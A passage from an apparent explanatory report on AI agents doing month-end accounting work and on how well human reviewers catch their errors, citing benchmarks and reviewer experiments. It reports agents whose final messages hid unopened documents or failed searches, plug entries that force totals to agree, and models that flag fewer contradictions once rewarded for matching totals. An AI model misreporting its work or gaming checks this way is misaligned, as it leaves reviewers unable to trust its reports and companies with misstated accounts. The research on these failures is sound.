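- C: "Accrue $31,000 for freight in May"

A and B are both 26 characters long and differ in one character, so their distance is 1/26, or about 0.04. C adds seven characters to A, so the distance between A and C is 7/33, or about 0.21. The $7,000 error therefore scores as a much smaller change than the harmless addition. In the main results, Khatchadourian and Franco counted two outputs as identical only if the distance was zero, so any rewording counted as a failure in GPT-OSS-120B's low score, even when every figure stayed the same.

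Their second measure, factual drift, ignores wording:

FD(O₁, O₂) = 1{citations differ} + 1{|num(O₁) − num(O₂)| > 0.05}

Each term is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. None of the three accruals cites a source, so the first term is 0. The pair A and B differs by $7,000 and scores 1, while the pair A and C scores 0. This result is much more useful to an accountant.

Khatchadourian and Franco describe the tolerance as 5 percent, but their printed formula uses an absolute difference of 0.05. They say a model that reports $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million fails the test. Under a 5 percent rule it would pass, because the difference is exactly 5 percent and only larger differences fail. It would also pass the printed formula if the amounts are in millions. If they are in dollars, it fails, but so does a difference of six cents. An absolute rule can also be too lax, since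 it would treat interest rates of 0.04 and 0.08 as the same. A company that borrows this measure should divide the difference by the expected amount and decide how to treat a difference of exactly 5 percent.

### Newer models and agents

That study tested five models, none of them current, and didn't cover agents that choose their own lookups. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 on 100 invented cases, half of them transaction alerts and half data-quality problems. Each model ran each case three times. Its decisions matched across runs 94 to 95 percent of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, including their inputs and results, matched only 45 to 52 percent of the time.

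In one case, a record lacked the code that identifies a security. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes in all three runs, but worded the search slightly differently in one. That search found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 similar cases. All three runs escalated the problem to a person, so a reviewer would see the difference only by opening the evidence.

Han ran 32 invented financial cases repeatedly through Claude Opus 5, for a total of 960 runs, and only one run departed from the usual verdict for its case. In that run, the model referred a clear credit approval to a person because of a single late payment. Han treats this as proof that the verdict can change, not as an estimate of how often it does.

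Answers to longer research tasks vary much more. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven times on the same 18 questions about companies. Each run met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. For three of the companies, the agent opened the filing for the wrong period in some runs but not others, and for a fourth it did so in six of the seven runs.

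### Repeatable answers can be wrong

A repeatable agent can still be wrong, for example by opening the wrong filing every time. In *DFAH-Bench*, a small Granite model had to escalate any difference of $10 or more between two records. It was given a $20 difference three times and chose the milder "investigate" each time.

Khatchadourian also compared two AI checkers that decided whether proposed bank actions followed written rules. The first gave its most common verdict on a case 98.7 percent of the time, but only 54.5 percent of its verdicts matched the rules. The second was less consistent, at 93.1 percent, but 82.6 percent of its verdicts matched the rules, so a bank choosing by consistency alone would have picked the less accurate checker.

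A system can also become more repeatable by responding less to the details of each case. Han passed cases through chains of AI agents, each of which summarised the work of earlier ones. A single agent cleared some of the eight money-laundering cases and escalated others, but a chain of 40 escalated all eight. Across all types of case, verdicts were more repeatable with 40 agents than with five, but the system distinguished less between cases.

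### Which reviews need repeatability

When a reviewer doubts an accrual, running the agent again is no substitute for re-performance. She learns little from getting the same answer twice, because the model can repeat its mistake. If the answers differ, she still has to open the purchase order to find out which is right.

Repeatability matters when a company checks one run and relies on another. The manufacturer might justify posting 360 small accruals without review because the agent got them right in testing. That only helps if the agent would do the same this month, so the company needs to repeat the test and compare the amounts and accounts, though not the wording. A few repeats are weak evidence of consistency. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent will give the same answer in all of three runs 73 percent of the time,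 and in all of eight runs 43 percent of the time.

The same applies to testing a new prompt. Galeone and colleagues used software that proposed changes to their agent and kept those that seemed to help. With one of the changes it kept, the agent met seven more criteria than before, but two runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven. Unless a finance team runs the old prompt several times, it can't tell an improvement from luck. Lenders also need repeatable decisions because two applicants with identical finances should get the same answer.

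A stored run record is enough when a person checks each item against independent evidence before it takes effect. The accountant compares each of the 40 large accruals with its order, so it doesn't matter if the agent would propose something else tomorrow. An auditor who asks about an entry six months later needs to know what the agent proposed, which documents it used and what the accountant did.

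A bank needs a record of a past decision, such as a declined loan or a closed alert, to explain it later. Even if the bank's system is highly repeatable, the old model may be gone. Four of the eight model services in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) shut down within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun that study. The agent's later account of its reasons can't replace the record, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends treating it as a claim to test against the records.

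Those records have to be complete. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the repeated runs still agreed perfectly with one another. Comparing the records with a separate log of completed calls exposed every deletion. A record can also include a setting that was never sent to the model. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs for the Claude models listed a temperature of zero, but the requests had left the setting out. Anyone repeating those runs from the logs would have started with the wrong configuration.

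## What the reviewer sees, and which errors stay out of sight

A company can store a complete run record and still show its reviewer very little of it. The approval screen usually shows the output and a short explanation. It often leaves out the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, failed tool calls and any items the agent never proposed.

### One accrual, from delivery to approval

Suppose the manufacturer orders 100 steel castings at $310 each. On 30 October a truck delivers 80, and the warehouse foreman finds that ten are cracked and must go back. The company owes for 70 castings, or $21,700, but the agent proposes an accrual of $24,800.

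| Step | What happens | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery note | The foreman signs for 80 castings and writes "10 cracked" in the margin | Nothing yet |
| Purchasing system | A clerk records 80 castings received and logs the ten returns on a separate list | The link between the delivery and the returns |
| Tool calls | The agent looks up the delivery, then searches the returns list, but the second search times out | The ten returns |
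| Retrieval | Software fetches the accounting policy and the supplier's latest invoices | The supplier's email about the cracked castings |
| Model's answer | The model multiplies 80 by $310 and gives the reason "80 received, no returns" | The fact that the search failed |
| Approval screen | The accountant sees the supplier, amount, account and reason | The prompt, documents and tool calls |

The accountant opens the purchase order, as her procedure requires. It shows 80 castings received at $310, so she approves an accrual that is $3,100 too high. A human preparer could have missed the returns too, but if his search had timed out, he would probably have tried again or mentioned it. "No returns" reads like the result of a completed search, and she would have to check the run record to learn that the search never finished.

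Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* shows what a user sees in a sample bank reconciliation. Claude lists discrepancies such as an unrecorded $35 bank fee, then offers 13 journal entries totalling $2,563.23 and states that they all balance. A suggested reply for the user begins "These entries look correct". An entry balances whenever its debits equal its credits, so an entry that posts a fee to the wrong account still balances.

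### Missing entries

If the agent proposes 400 accruals when it should have proposed 401, the accountant gets a list that looks complete. She can correct any row on it, but the list doesn't show her that a cost is missing. At the manufacturer, the agent is most likely to miss costs without a purchase order, because it starts from those orders. If an engineer phones a consultant about a broken press, the consultant might do $12,000 of work in October and send the invoice in November. The accountant would check a cost that large if it were on her list.

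The same thing can happen when a company uses AI to look for errors. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, had AI agents audit the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies, each with two planted errors. An agent could make up to 60 tool calls. In 38 to 42 percent of runs, the two main agents used up all their calls and reported no findings. A reviewer who saw only the empty list could conclude that the filing had no errors.

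The better of the two agents found 58 percent of the errors that fixed rules can detect. An ordinary rules program, which the agent could have run as one of its tools, found 93 percent. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because one of the files revealed which kinds of error they had planted. If anything, that should have made the agents' job easier.

### Errors that never reach the queue

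With its original threshold of 95, the hypothetical reconciliation agent posts 8,500 of its 10,000 monthly matches without sending them to the exception queue. If 1 percent of those are wrong, the accounts contain 85 errors that the reviewers never see.

A wrong match can score higher than a correct one. Suppose two customers, Northgate Supplies and Northgate Services, each owe $4,200, and a $4,200 payment arrives with the reference "Northgate". The agent might credit the wrong customer and give the match a score of 98. A correct match for a payment that covers parts of three invoices might score only 70. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, recommends reviewing transactions the system matched with high confidence as well as those it held back.

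### Wrong and outdated sources

The manufacturer's agent might price a freight accrual from a carrier's old contract and miss a later amendment that raised the rates. The accountant follows the link to the source and finds a genuine contract with the right carrier and the rate the agent used. She would notice the error only if she knew about the amendment. The research agent that Galeone and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when it opened a company's filing for the wrong period, so its figures could match that filing exactly and still not be the ones requested.

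The link can also lead to a document that doesn't support the entry. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models bundles of invented business documents, some of them irrelevant, and asked for journal entries that cited their evidence. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, 52 percent of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. The marking was strict, since one missing or extra document made a citation wrong. Stronger instructions about citations lowered the figure by only 1.4 percentage points.

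An accountant who opens the links may catch this. If she is short of time, the link alone may persuade her that the entry has support.

### Misleading explanations

An agent's written explanation is part of the model's answer. It may describe what the agent did, but it isn't a log.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a test that the companies Mercor and Ramp built. An agent using the model Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a fictional law firm had recorded costs it paid for clients. Some of these costs should have been recorded as assets and others as expenses. The agent reported that the two records of client costs agreed, both at $0.00, and that three further comparisons passed. It proposed new labels for three small items and said the ledger needed no dollar adjustment.

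The totals did agree, but the asset account was at zero partly because the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense. The agent had found the bills for those fees but had never opened the document that explained how to treat them, and its final message didn't reveal this. The agent did say in that message that the records of two other cases still needed review, which may have made its work look more thorough than it was.

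This run shows why a reviewer needs to know which documents the agent opened as well as what it concluded. A single run is not enough to estimate how often explanations mislead.

### Totals forced to agree

When two totals differ, a bookkeeper in a hurry can add an entry for the difference instead of finding its cause. Accountants call this a plug. Suppose the manufacturer's bank statement shows $350 more than its ledger. The agent records $350 of miscellaneous income and reports that the account reconciles. If the money was a customer's payment, the company has overstated its income and may chase a customer who has already paid. The reviewer sees a difference of zero, which is what she hopes to see.

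Tumpati and colleagues found that feedback about totals can have a side effect. They ran each model's journal entries through a ledger program, told the model where the result differed from the balance sheet it had reported, and let it revise its answer once. Across three model families, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

But some document bundles contained deliberate contradictions, and the right response to these was to report the problem and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, smaller models became 13 to 52 percentage points worse at identifying the contradictions. A finance team that tells its agent to keep working until the totals agree might likewise get more matching totals and fewer warnings.

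### Actions taken before the review

An agent with email access could already have asked the supplier to confirm the $24,800 for the castings before the accountant reviews the accrual, even though an approve button suggests that nothing has happened yet. The accountant can still reject the accrual, but the supplier would already have the wrong figure in writing. A wrong ledger entry is usually easy to reverse, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be hard to recover.

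Some systems are designed to remove the early review. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent for "zero-touch journal entry processing". The term suggests that no person handles a routine entry before it posts, so any human review would come afterwards.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, June 2026) examined how often people build an approval step into automated work. The study covers 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where users connect AI models to email, databases and other services with little or no programming. The table shows how the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message or updating a database.

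| Route from the model to an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a person on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Through automatic rules or checks only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No route found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Model's path not traceable | 372 | 6.20% |

Direct and rule-based action together account for 68.32 percent of the templates. Of the templates whose output could reach an outside action, 3.9 percent had a person between the output and the action.

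The templates are a poor guide to what finance departments do. Many may be tutorials or demonstrations, and they cover all kinds of work, most commonly generating text such as emails and marketing posts. A company that adopts a template can add its own approval step, and a person may review the result in another program, for example when the workflow saves an email as a draft. Tang and colleagues studied the designs but did not watch any run. Still, a small finance team that starts from a public template will seldom find a human approval step already in it.

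### What the invoice workflow did not check

One of the templates tracks invoice payments. A user uploads an invoice to the messaging service Slack, and text-recognition software turns it into text. Claude extracts details such as the vendor, the total and the amount due, and a program then repairs the format of Claude's answer and standardises the numbers. The workflow sets aside duplicates, compares the remaining invoices with a database and chooses the next action for each. In ambiguous cases, it sends a message on Slack, and a person decides whether to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it.

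These checks catch badly formatted answers, duplicates and conflicts with existing records, but none of them fully tests whether the extracted details match the original invoice. If the text-recognition software misreads $1,480 as $7,480, Claude receives the wrong amount and may extract it without error. The amount is a valid number and the invoice isn't a duplicate, so nobody gets a message unless something conflicts with the database. A misread invoice number could also make a real duplicate look new.

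Tang and colleagues counted a template as human-mediated if at least one path to an outside action went through a person. Some of the 2.78 percent may therefore work like this one, where a person sees only the ambiguous items.

### Older errors and language-model errors

Ghani argues that companies designed their traditional reviews to find human errors, such as wrong calculations and badly copied data. Many of these errors leave visible signs. If a clerk types $4,500 instead of $5,400, the amount no longer matches the invoice. The difference is also divisible by nine, as it always is when someone swaps two neighbouring digits, and bookkeepers have long used this as a clue. A missing signature leaves a blank space. A language model can make errors that pass the same checks:

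| What an older checklist looks for | A language-model error that passes | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed digits | The right amount from the wrong month's invoice | The amount matches a real document |
| A missing signature or reference | A plausible invoice number that the model invented | The field is full |
| Debits that don't equal credits | A repair recorded as new equipment | The entry balances |
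| The same invoice number twice | One cost accrued from both an order and an email | The two references differ |

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) measured the contrast between arithmetic and judgement. It gave 12 models the evidence behind 118 cryptocurrency transactions at seven real organisations and compared the models' journal entries with the ones the organisations had posted. The amounts matched 97.8 percent of the time, but the account that mattered most matched only 56.3 percent of the time, even though both figures use each model's best answer in three attempts.

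Accounts were harder for the models to get right than amounts. The models were given the transaction values, but they typically had to choose from more than 500 accounts. Khattab and colleagues, who work at the accounting company Entendre Finance, also counted an account as wrong if it differed from the organisation's own choice, although another accountant might have defended it. Even so, a reviewer who spends most of her time on amounts would be checking what the models usually got right.

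The reviewer also loses a useful hint. A junior accountant who is unsure of a figure may put a question mark beside it or ask about it, and the reviewer then looks more closely. AI output can look equally polished throughout. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, writes that "AI severs confidence from correctness", which makes it harder to find the parts that need scrutiny.

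People make errors of judgement too, and good reviewers have always looked for them. Models can also misread digits, as the invoice example shows. The old checks are still worth doing, but an entry that passes them may contain a kind of error they were never likely to catch.

### Tests on accounting work

APEX-Accounting, which 42 experienced accountants helped create, is among the broadest tests of models on month-end work. In July 2026, Benchek and colleagues reported results for nine models on 160 tasks at ten invented companies. The tasks included reconciliations, data entry and accruals, and each model tried each task eight times.

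Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4 percent of the marking criteria on average and 51.0 percent in its weakest category, which includes accruals. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts, and on 58 percent of the tasks no model succeeded in any attempt. These scores probably understate how well models do routine work, because Benchek and colleagues selected tasks that were hard for three earlier models.

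They also classified 74 failures by the three best models. Depending on the model, 59 to 79 percent were reasoning errors, and none came from misusing a tool. The models often found the right documents and then drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A reviewer who checked only that the amount was right and that a supporting document existed might have approved the release.

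In *FinBalance*, the best of six models produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46 percent of the time. Some models did much better on individual entries than on the totals. When Tumpati and colleagues added up DeepSeek Chat's entries with a ledger program, the resulting balance sheet was right in 47.3 percent of cases, but the balance sheet the model reported was right in only 6.7 percent. An accountant who checked every entry and found them all correct could still sign a wrong balance sheet.

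Two other tests give less detail about where review would fail. The accounting software company DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3 percent accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In 2025, Penrose published AccountingBench, which compared how well models and a human accountant closed the books of a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes the result as a failure for AI accountants, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

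The three tests with detailed results, *APEX-Accounting*, *Crypto Accounting Bench* and *FinBalance*, score the models' output without a reviewer's corrections. They give some idea of the errors that could reach a reviewer, but they don't measure how many she would catch.

### Documented cases

Few AI errors that passed human review in finance are well documented. The best-known cases involve reports that large accounting firms published or gave to clients, rather than ledger entries, tax filings or money-laundering alerts.

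Ghani describes four cases. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented citations, and a similar case at Deloitte Canada followed a month later. EY Canada withdrew a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60 percent of its references were invented. In June, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported that a KPMG International publication about AI agents contained inaccurate case studies.

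Ghani infers that someone reviewed these reports, because he finds it almost impossible that the firms would have published them without review. He doesn't describe what the reviewers did, so the cases are weak evidence about any particular kind of review. Ordinary checks could also have exposed some of the errors. EY Canada's summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50 percent unused, but later pages gave more than $200 billion as the unused part alone. A reviewer who compared the passages would have noticed the contradiction, and one who looked up the references would have found that many did not exist.

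These cases became public partly because outsiders could read the reports and check the citations, but nobody outside the manufacturer can compare its $24,800 accrual with the foreman's note. If the company finds the error in November, it will probably correct the entry without telling anyone.

Surveys suggest that more errors get through than the public cases show. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26 percent of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached outsiders or the board. Workiva sells reporting software, and the figure doesn't show whether a person had reviewed the output first or whether the errors affected the accounts.

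Many organisations may not know how often their own AI fails. KPMG (2026) found that only 29 percent track where AI adoption fails. Public corrections of company accounts don't show this either. They fell by almost a fifth in 2025 (Hood, *Financial restatements drop 18%*, 2026), but they include only errors that someone found and that were serious enough to correct publicly. The total also doesn't separate AI errors from human ones.

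## How well reviewers catch errors under real workloads

Suppose the manufacturer's agent accrues $31,000 for a delivery of valves, but the purchase order shows $13,000. The accountant has the order open beside the entry, and her procedure requires her to compare the two amounts, but she approves the entry anyway. The procedure still fits the agent and the evidence is on her screen, so the fault lies in how she carried out the review, which the PCAOB would call a deficiency in operation.

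Mistakes like this seem common. In the experiment most similar to her job, finance and HR managers missed more than half of the errors.

### Why people miss errors they can see

Automation bias is partly reasonable. The accountant has approved hundreds of the agent's entries, nearly all of them correct, so she usually loses nothing by accepting the next one. In the Workiva survey, 84 percent of executives trusted AI to be accurate, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*.

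Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. The accountant might arrive at $31,000 if she estimated a freight cost from the delivery records herself. But if the agent has already written $38,000, she may look for reasons that figure could be right, and a fuel surcharge will seem to explain most of the gap. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time, so the problem may be worse at month-end, when reviewers are rushed.

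Attention also fades when errors are rare. If 1 percent of the agent's entries are wrong and each entry takes six minutes to check, the accountant does about ten hours of checking for every error she encounters. At 40 entries a month, she encounters one every two and a half months. A better model makes the job even duller. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, she would go about two years between errors and would have to stay alert throughout.

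*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), published in American Banker in June, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation bias. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in the article, "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks." Hall is an outside expert, though, and bankers' worries don't measure how many errors their reviewers miss. Wolters Kluwer (2026), in its index of AI risk in US banking, also names automation bias as a central concern.

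Reviewers can lose the skill that review depends on, or never acquire it. An accountant who prepared accruals for ten years knows that one foundry often delivers short and that one carrier bills fuel separately. Her successor, who has only reviewed the agent's list, has had little chance to learn this. According to the audit software company Fieldguide, a PCAOB publication raised a similar concern that new auditors may struggle to learn how to challenge AI's answers. Deloitte considers it still unclear how automation will affect junior roles in the long term. These are opinions rather than measurements, and deskilling is the least well supported of the four explanations here.

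### How many errors people catch

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. About half worked in finance and checked budgets, while the rest worked in human resources and checked job descriptions. Those who thought an AI tool had written the drafts caught 41 percent of the errors, and 70 percent of the passages they flagged were wrong. These figures leave out 100 managers who submitted no reviewed documents. The paper is a preliminary draft. It combines the results for the two professions, so finance managers alone may have done better or worse.

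Two other experiments show which kinds of error people tend to miss. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents such as research reports and contracts. They mainly wanted to test AI models, but they also measured how many errors people found. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check carbon emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures by hand to control the errors. These workers weren't finance staff, although checking a figure against a source table is a familiar task in finance.

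| Experiment | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | All planted errors in budgets and job descriptions | 41% |
| He and colleagues | General, such as an impossible date | 61% |
| He and colleagues | Financial knowledge, such as the wrong term or law | 45% |
| He and colleagues | Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 44% |
| Beck and colleagues | Wrong digits | 82% |
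| Beck and colleagues | Right table, wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure that breaks the rules for the task | 31% |

The percentages from the Chinese documents are consistent with a test of only 96 errors, so the small gap between knowledge and reasoning errors means little. Both experiments suggest that people catch most errors they can see by comparing two numbers, but far fewer of those that require them to know a rule or connect distant parts of a document. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, models usually got the amounts right but often chose a different account from the organisation. If that holds for other accounting work, reviewers are worst at catching the errors that models are most likely to make.

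All three experiments had many more errors than a company would tolerate in its accruals. Four of the last seven figures each online worker checked were wrong. If attention fades as errors become rarer, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than the table shows. But an accountant has advantages the participants lacked, such as knowing her suppliers and being able to phone the warehouse.

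### Whether it matters that AI wrote the draft

Wiles and colleagues told some of the managers that the same drafts came from a human employee named Alex. On average, these managers caught almost exactly the same share of errors. A third group, who thought the drafts came from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, did about as well. So the managers' poor results had little to do with who they thought wrote the drafts. They may have done poorly simply because it is hard to check somebody else's finished document in four minutes.

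This doesn't rule out automation bias or anchoring, because every manager started from a draft and every online worker in the emissions experiment started from a suggested figure. To measure the effect of these starting points, researchers would need a comparison group that prepares the same budget or extracts the same figure from scratch.

The "AI employee" label did seem to matter at companies that list AI agents on their organisation charts, where 23 percent of the managers in the wider survey worked. Managers at these companies caught 37 percent of the errors when they thought the author was an AI tool, but about 30 percent when they thought it was an AI employee. With the employee label, they also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by members of the same team, summarises Kropp, Bedard and colleagues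 (2026) and gives an 18 percent drop in errors caught, without limiting it to such companies.

The result is suggestive at best. If the 23 percent share also held in the experiment, there were only about 55 such managers for each version of the label. The comparison isn't in the public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). Still, a finance department loses nothing by calling its agent a tool.

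Loan officers have a harder task, because unfair lending is a pattern across many files and each decision may look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the AI equally often whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). The version programmed for fairness reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

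### Reviewers who reject correct output

A reviewer who distrusts AI can also add errors, for example by changing a correct $31,000 accrual to $38,000. In the Wiles experiment, three in ten of the managers' flags were false alarms. In the emissions experiment, one correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to report emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of the workers handled it correctly.

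Auditors sometimes discount good advice because it relies on AI, according to research that Gies College of Business (2026) describes. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers write that experienced auditors may see such advice as a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete, and may dismiss it to protect their self-regard. If so, the same accountant might approve routine accruals with little scrutiny but resist the AI on the difficult judgements she takes pride in.

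AI can also help people find errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without AI to 96.4 percent with it.

A study by He and colleagues compared how well people and AI found errors planted in financial documents, but didn't test them working together. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, caught more errors than people in all three categories, including 57 percent of the reasoning errors, compared with 44 percent for people. But only 28 percent of the reasoning errors it reported were real, or about five false alarms for every two real errors. About five of every six human reports were right. GPT-4o also had an unusual advantage because the researchers had used it to write and screen the planted errors. A current model might do much better as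 a second checker, but the accountant would still need time to investigate its false alarms.

### Ninety seconds per entry

The manufacturer's accountant checks 40 of the 400 accruals, which takes her four hours at six minutes each. Checking the other 360 as well would bring the total to 40 hours, a full working week in the middle of the month-end close. If she has ten hours to check all 400, she can spend 90 seconds on each.

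In six minutes, the accountant can open the order, find the delivery record, look for returns, check the price and think about whether the account is right. In 90 seconds, she can probably only open the order and compare one amount. That would be enough to catch the valve error, if she was paying attention, but not a repair recorded as new equipment. The online workers averaged 48 seconds per table after their first three, but they had the source table and the rules on the same screen, while the accountant has to find her documents first.

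Even so, a hurried check of every entry can catch more errors than a careful check of a sample. Suppose 20 of the 400 accruals are wrong, and the accountant catches 80 percent of errors when she spends six minutes on each entry and 40 percent when she spends 90 seconds (both rates are invented). If she hurries through all 400, she catches eight errors. If she spends the same ten hours on 100 entries picked at random, she catches about four of the five errors they are likely to contain.

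The answer changes for errors that take longer to spot. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of wrong accounts at 90 seconds per entry, hurrying through all 400 entries catches two of the 20 errors, while carefully checking 100 still catches four. Carefully checking a random quarter of the list catches more errors only when the hurried detection rate is less than a quarter of the careful one. The company therefore needs to know what kinds of error its agent makes before it spreads a reviewer's time across the whole list.

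Many organisations don't check all of their AI output. In a McKinsey survey cited by Accounting Today's *Humans*, 27 percent of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees review all of its content before use. A similar share said employees check 20 percent or less. The survey isn't specific to finance.

### Why approval rates are misleading

Companies usually have good records of how many items reviewers approved and who signed, because approval software collects both automatically. Neither shows how well anyone reviewed. Here are four hypothetical accountants, each with the same 400 accruals, of which 20 are wrong:

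| Accountant | Wrong entries rejected | Correct entries rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 2 | 95% |
| Hurried | 8 | 4 | 97% |
| Confused | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Each of the four accountants leaves a signed list of 400 reviewed entries. The careful one and the confused one have the same approval rate, and a manager might prefer the hurried one, whose list causes fewer delays.

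A falling override rate, meaning that people overrule the AI less often, is ambiguous too. Deloitte warns that oversight can become "ceremonial" and that falling override rates weaken control even when the model performs as well as before. But override rates also fall when a model improves. To tell weaker oversight from a better model, the company has to know how many entries were wrong.

### Planted errors, later corrections and time per item

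A reviewer's detection rate can be measured by planting a known number of errors. Suppose an accountant reviews a list of entries each month, and someone else adds five false ones, keeps a private record of them and makes sure they can't post to the ledger. If she sees 20 of these over four months and catches eight, her detection rate is 40 percent, although with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 percent.

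The company can use this rate to estimate how many errors she missed. If she also found eight real errors in those four months, her lists probably contained about 20, and about 12 went into the accounts. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so copies of the agent's past mistakes work better than invented typing errors. It also helps to plant errors in both directions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts deliberately wrong marks for student work, some too harsh and some too lenient. A finance team could plant accruals that are too low as well as too high, since an accountant may look harder at large costs.

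A company that tests its accountants by planting errors will distort the results if it plants too many, because an accountant who expects an error on every page will be more alert than usual. The company should also count how many correct entries she rejects, since she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

A company can use later corrections to measure how well reviewers catch real errors. Most accruals can eventually be checked against the supplier's invoice. For the castings that the accountant approved at $24,800, the invoice would show $21,700, and the company could then check whether anything on her screen would have revealed the difference. Nothing did, so that miss shouldn't count against her, but her miss on the valves should. For money-laundering alerts, a second analyst would have to reinvestigate some closed cases without seeing the first decision.

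Time per item can expose a review that didn't happen. If the accountant approved 400 entries in 20 minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have opened the orders. But a longer time is little evidence that she checked them properly. In the emissions experiment, workers averaged 55 seconds both on the screens they got right and on those they got wrong. Total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower workers were more accurate once Beck and colleagues had adjusted for other differences between workers. A reviewer who knows that the company is timing her can also leave an entry open without reading it.

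An expert in Crosman's article recommends comparing reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. Wiles and colleagues made a similar comparison by letting managers ask for a second reviewer. When this was free, 98 percent did. When the researchers paid managers who asked for help after catching less than half the errors, and penalised those who asked when they hadn't needed it, the share asking fell to 45 percent. In the main comparison group, only 58 percent made the choice that fitted how well they had done, which is not much better than chance. Reviewers' own doubts about an entry are therefore a poor way to decide which entries get a second review.

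### Which remedies work

These experiments give little support for short training courses, the usual first response to missed errors. All the online workers read three screens of instructions and saw two worked examples, and the rules stayed at the bottom of every screen. They still caught only 31 percent of the errors that required them to apply those rules, and those who spent longer on the instructions were no more accurate. Longer training on a company's own cases might work better, and the company could test this by measuring the accountant's detection rate on planted errors before and after the course.

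Warnings seem to work better when they are specific. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, people chose suitable candidates more often after researchers told them about the AI's error rates and biases. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help. By analogy, a banner reminding the accountant that she is responsible for every entry is probably useless. With a note that the agent put 6 percent of last quarter's freight costs in the wrong account, she would at least know to check the freight entries.

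Beck and colleagues showed some workers three wrong AI figures at the start and others three correct ones, and the two groups did about equally well afterwards. The researchers also offered half the workers an extra £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but this didn't help either. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying their best.

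Extra steps can help or hurt depending on where the company puts them. When workers had to enter the correct value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't fall and may have risen slightly, from 66 to 68 percent. Many approval screens have the same design, with one click to approve and a form to fill in to reject. This design is a poor fit for a company that worries more about missed errors than false alarms, because it discourages reviewers from rejecting figures.

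Requiring a reason for each approval would shift some of the effort to approving. Fortune (2024) described a field test in which this kind of deliberate friction made people engage more with AI-written text, though it also advised companies to keep testing such measures and avoid making them too burdensome. With 400 accruals, a reason that takes 20 seconds to write would take up more than two of the accountant's ten hours, and by the thirtieth entry she would probably be pasting "agrees to order". If she had to enter the quantity from the delivery note instead, she would find it harder to fake, and software could check her entry against the purchasing system.

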